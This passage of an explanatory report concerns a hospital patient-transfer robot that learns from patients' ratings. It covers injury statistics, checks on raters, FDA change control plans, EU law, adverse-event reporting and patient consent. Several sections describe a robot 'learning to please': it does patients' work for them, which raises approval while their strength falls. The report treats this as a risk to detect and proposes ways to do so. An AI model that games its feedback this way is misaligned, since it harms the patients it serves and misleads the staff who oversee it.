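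The figures also depend on what share of injuries people report, which is rarely known. If 3,000 sessions of one version pass without a report, the hospital can be 95% confident that reported injuries occur less than about once in 1,000 sessions. But the true injury rate could be as high as one in 500 if people report half of all injuries, or one in 250 if they report a quarter. An absence of reports is therefore weaker evidence of safety on a ward where patients rarely complain.

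The safety argument for a robot that keeps learning needs evidence that still applies after the robot changes. Fixed limits on what the robot can do make this possible if the hospital has tested everything they allow, because every version then stays within the tested range. The alternative is to test each new version before it meets patients. If a mannequin registers every harmful pull, about 1,500 trials give a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 500. A machine can run those trials overnight, but a mannequin can't reproduce a patient's sore joints or panic.

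Warning signs that occur more often than injuries would help too. Suppose the force on a patient's arm exceeds a safe level in one session in 25, and the robot's sensors record it each time. The hospital would then have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once within 74 sessions, well before the next change of policy. This works only if high force precedes injuries, which the hospital would have to check against its records.

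### Checking the raters

The claim that the raters are fit for their purpose also needs evidence that is kept up to date. Researchers have tried several suitable checks, but mostly to study ratings rather than to control a robot that was learning from them.

| Check | What it can reveal | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded test cases, in which the right answer is known in advance | Raters who miss faults | Laboratory researchers, with recordings of robots succeeding and failing; regular use on wards is a proposal |
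| Repeat ratings of the same behaviour | Inconsistency, drift and growing familiarity | Researchers studying exoskeleton wearers and therapists who grade skin damage |
| Audits against video, sensors or logs | Ratings that don't fit what happened | The Singapore and Canadian trial teams |
| Several kinds of rater | Faults that one group cannot see or will not mention | Researchers comparing patients with staff on pain and comfort |
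| Follow-up of outcomes | Harm or lost benefit that appears later | Clinical researchers do this routinely; using it to control a robot's learning from ratings is a proposal |
| An alarm when ratings and outcomes part | A robot that is learning to please | A proposal |

Seeded cases would suit staff better than patients. A hospital can't give a patient a harmful transfer to see whether she objects, but it can show a nurse 20 recordings in which an arm drags or a strap slips. If she must catch at least 16 to pass, a nurse who catches 90% of such faults would pass about 96% of the time, and one who catches half would pass less than 1% of the time. The faulty recordings have to be mixed with good ones, or a nurse who objects to everything would pass. The test also measures only what she notices at a screen when she knows she is rating, and she may notice less at the end of a night shift.

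Audits have the best record so far. In the Canadian trial, software logs showed that operators were avoiding answers that stopped the robot, which no survey had shown. Audits need to cover a random sample of sessions as well as those that drew complaints. Reviewing only complaints would miss a polite patient who gave a high rating but whose video shows her straining to reach.

When different kinds of raters disagree, the hospital should keep their scores separate. If patients give a lift 9 and therapists give it 3, the average of 6 hides the disagreement. Someone can watch the video to find out whether the patients are judging comfort while the therapists are judging exercise.

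An alarm that compares ratings with outcomes would be slow, because a rise in approval can become clear before a fall in success does. In the earlier invented example, approval rose from 59% to 74% as the robot moved to the easier method, while the share of sessions that built strength fell from 50% to 40%. With 100 sessions before the change and 100 after it, the rise in approval is 2.3 times its standard error, which is fairly clear. The fall in success is only 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be chance. With about 400 measured sessions on each side, the fall would reach 2.9 times its standard error. A cautious hospital would pause learning whenever approval rises sharply, keep the robot on its last approved version, and resume learning once therapists have measured enough patients.

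### Change plans in the United States

US law offers a route for medical devices that are meant to change. A maker can include a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI. The plan has three parts:

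- **Description of modifications:** what the maker intends to change.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will develop, test and introduce each change.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials explained that such plans are optional. A plan covers a change only if it describes that change and the maker follows the plan's methods and meets its performance criteria. Otherwise the maker must work out whether it needs a new application, which it usually does.

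According to the National Law Review, a legal news site, the guidance covers both changes that software makes by itself, sometimes called continuous learning, and changes that a person reviews. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) adds that planned changes should be specific, limited and verifiable, and must stay within the device's intended use. The maker should also state whether a change will be the same everywhere or differ locally. The standing-up robot could fit this scheme. Its plan might let the software vary the robot's pace between two tested speeds on each ward, but not change its maximum force.

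The guidance addresses the quality of ratings only indirectly. Its 2024 version divides the modification protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. None of these headings is specific to ratings, though an FDA reviewer could ask about ratings under data management. Much depends on the performance criteria. If a maker promised only that the average comfort rating would not fall, the robot that learned to do its patients' work for them would pass at every update, but it would fail a criterion based on patients' measured strength.

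The guidance is also not binding, and it applies only to medical devices. The FDA may never review a companion robot sold without a medical purpose.

More rules may follow. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind the newer talking robots. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the discussion paper covers monitoring after sale and suggests matching scrutiny to a device's clinical importance and autonomy. The paper is not policy, and the agency took comments on it until 19 October. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that guidance on AI and surgical robots is among the agency's priorities for its 2027 financial year. An international group of regulators has also issued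 guidance on change plans for software, but Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) notes that it covers only software changes. This limit matters because a robot's new software may behave differently with a worn motor.

### European law and the standards for robots

Three EU laws can apply to a learning robot in a hospital. This is their position in December 2026:

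| Law | When it applies | Requirements that matter for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Since May 2021 | Makers must control risks, show clinical evidence and look for harm after sale |
| AI Act | In force since August 2024; after a postponement, the duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices start in August 2028 | Training data must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible; makers must limit harmful feedback loops in systems that keep learning |
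| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | A machine whose behaviour evolves must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct it |

None of these laws sets a test that patients' ratings have to pass, though the AI Act comes closest. Its rule on feedback loops concerns systems whose biased outputs affect the data they later learn from. A robot that is praised for doing too much, and then does more because of the praise, seems to be an example. The Act's rule on errors in training data is harder to apply. If a patient gives five stars out of courtesy, her rating is recorded accurately. It becomes an error only when someone uses it to measure how safe the transfer was, so a maker would first have to write down what each rating is supposed to measure.

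The Machinery Regulation supports fixed limits, but a robot could stay within its task and movement space and still do work that the patient needs to do herself. For a robot that is also a medical device, machinery rules apply only where they are more specific than the medical device rules.

Technical standards give makers more detailed tests. IEC 80601-2-78 covers rehabilitation robots that physically interact with patients, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots that are not medical devices. Both mainly address the safety of the machine itself, and neither has a procedure for deciding whether a patient's rating is good enough to learn from. Adigun and colleagues found in 2021 that the standards for industrial and collaborative robots did not specifically describe how to handle the risks of machine learning.

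A maker could therefore meet all these rules without measuring whether its raters are right. A hospital that wants that evidence will have to ask for it when buying the robot.

### What adverse-event reports can and cannot show

None of the trials or makers' accounts cited here reports an injury caused by a wrong rating. This is weak reassurance, because none of them describes a robot in clinical service that learns from patients' ratings.

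Public databases of adverse events would be a poor place to look for injuries caused by what a robot learned from ratings. A report normally describes the device, what happened and how the patient was hurt. If a robot had learned from praise to pull harder, the report would probably read "robot pulled patient's arm" and might list the cause as a software fault or a staff mistake. To trace the injury to ratings, an investigator would need to know which version of the software was running, how it differed from the one before, and which ratings had produced the difference.

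A hospital can make it easier to investigate whether learning contributed to an injury by having the robot store its version number with every session and by keeping the ratings used to train each version. If a patient is hurt during a transfer, an investigator could then repeat the transfer on a mannequin with an earlier version. If the earlier version pulls gently and the later one does not, the ratings collected between them are worth examining. Databases of injury reports rarely record how many times people used a device, so even a good collection of reports would not give a rate of injury.

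### Consent, and the right not to train the robot

A patient who agrees to let a robot help her stand has not necessarily agreed to let it learn from her, so a hospital should ask for each permission separately. She may welcome the help but not want her groans, facial expressions or star ratings to shape how the robot treats other patients.

The patient also needs to know that the robot changes. Healthcare Dive reports that, under the FDA's guidance, the labelling of a device with a change plan should explain that its performance may change. That labelling goes to the hospital that buys the robot, so someone has to tell the patient that the robot may move differently from last week, when she got used to it, and that this is partly because of what other patients preferred.

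Patients must be able to refuse to train the robot without consequences. If the only alternative is a long wait for two nurses, few will refuse. The simplest solution is a setting that turns learning off for one patient and leaves her with the last approved version of the robot. The setting should stop the robot from learning from signals that software infers from her voice or expression, as well as from the ratings she enters. The robot must still stop when she asks, and staff should still record any injury, because neither depends on her agreeing to train it.

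Letting a patient withdraw later is harder, because deleting her ratings from a database does not undo what the robot has already learned from them. The maker could retrain the policy without her data or return to a version from before she took part. Both require the records that an investigator would need after an injury. If the maker has pooled her ratings with thousands of others, removing them would barely change the robot's behaviour, but she may reasonably want them removed anyway.

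Refusals can also distort what the robot learns. Suppose 30 patients in 100 find a transfer painful. Half of those 30 refuse to rate it, while only seven of the other 70 refuse. The robot receives ratings from 78 people, of whom 15 found the transfer painful, so the share appears to be 19% instead of 30%. The hospital has no right to make the others answer, but it can count refusals for each version of the robot and, if they rise, review the recordings that patients have allowed it to keep.

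Patients with delirium or advanced dementia may be unable to consent to the transfer or to the robot learning from their ratings. Depending on local law, a relative or doctor may be able to agree to the transfer for them, but the case for letting the robot learn from their ratings is weak when nobody can tell what the ratings mean. If the hospital leaves these patients out, the robot will learn only from people who are more alert. Staff would then have to choose settings for the patients who cannot rate, and test those settings separately.
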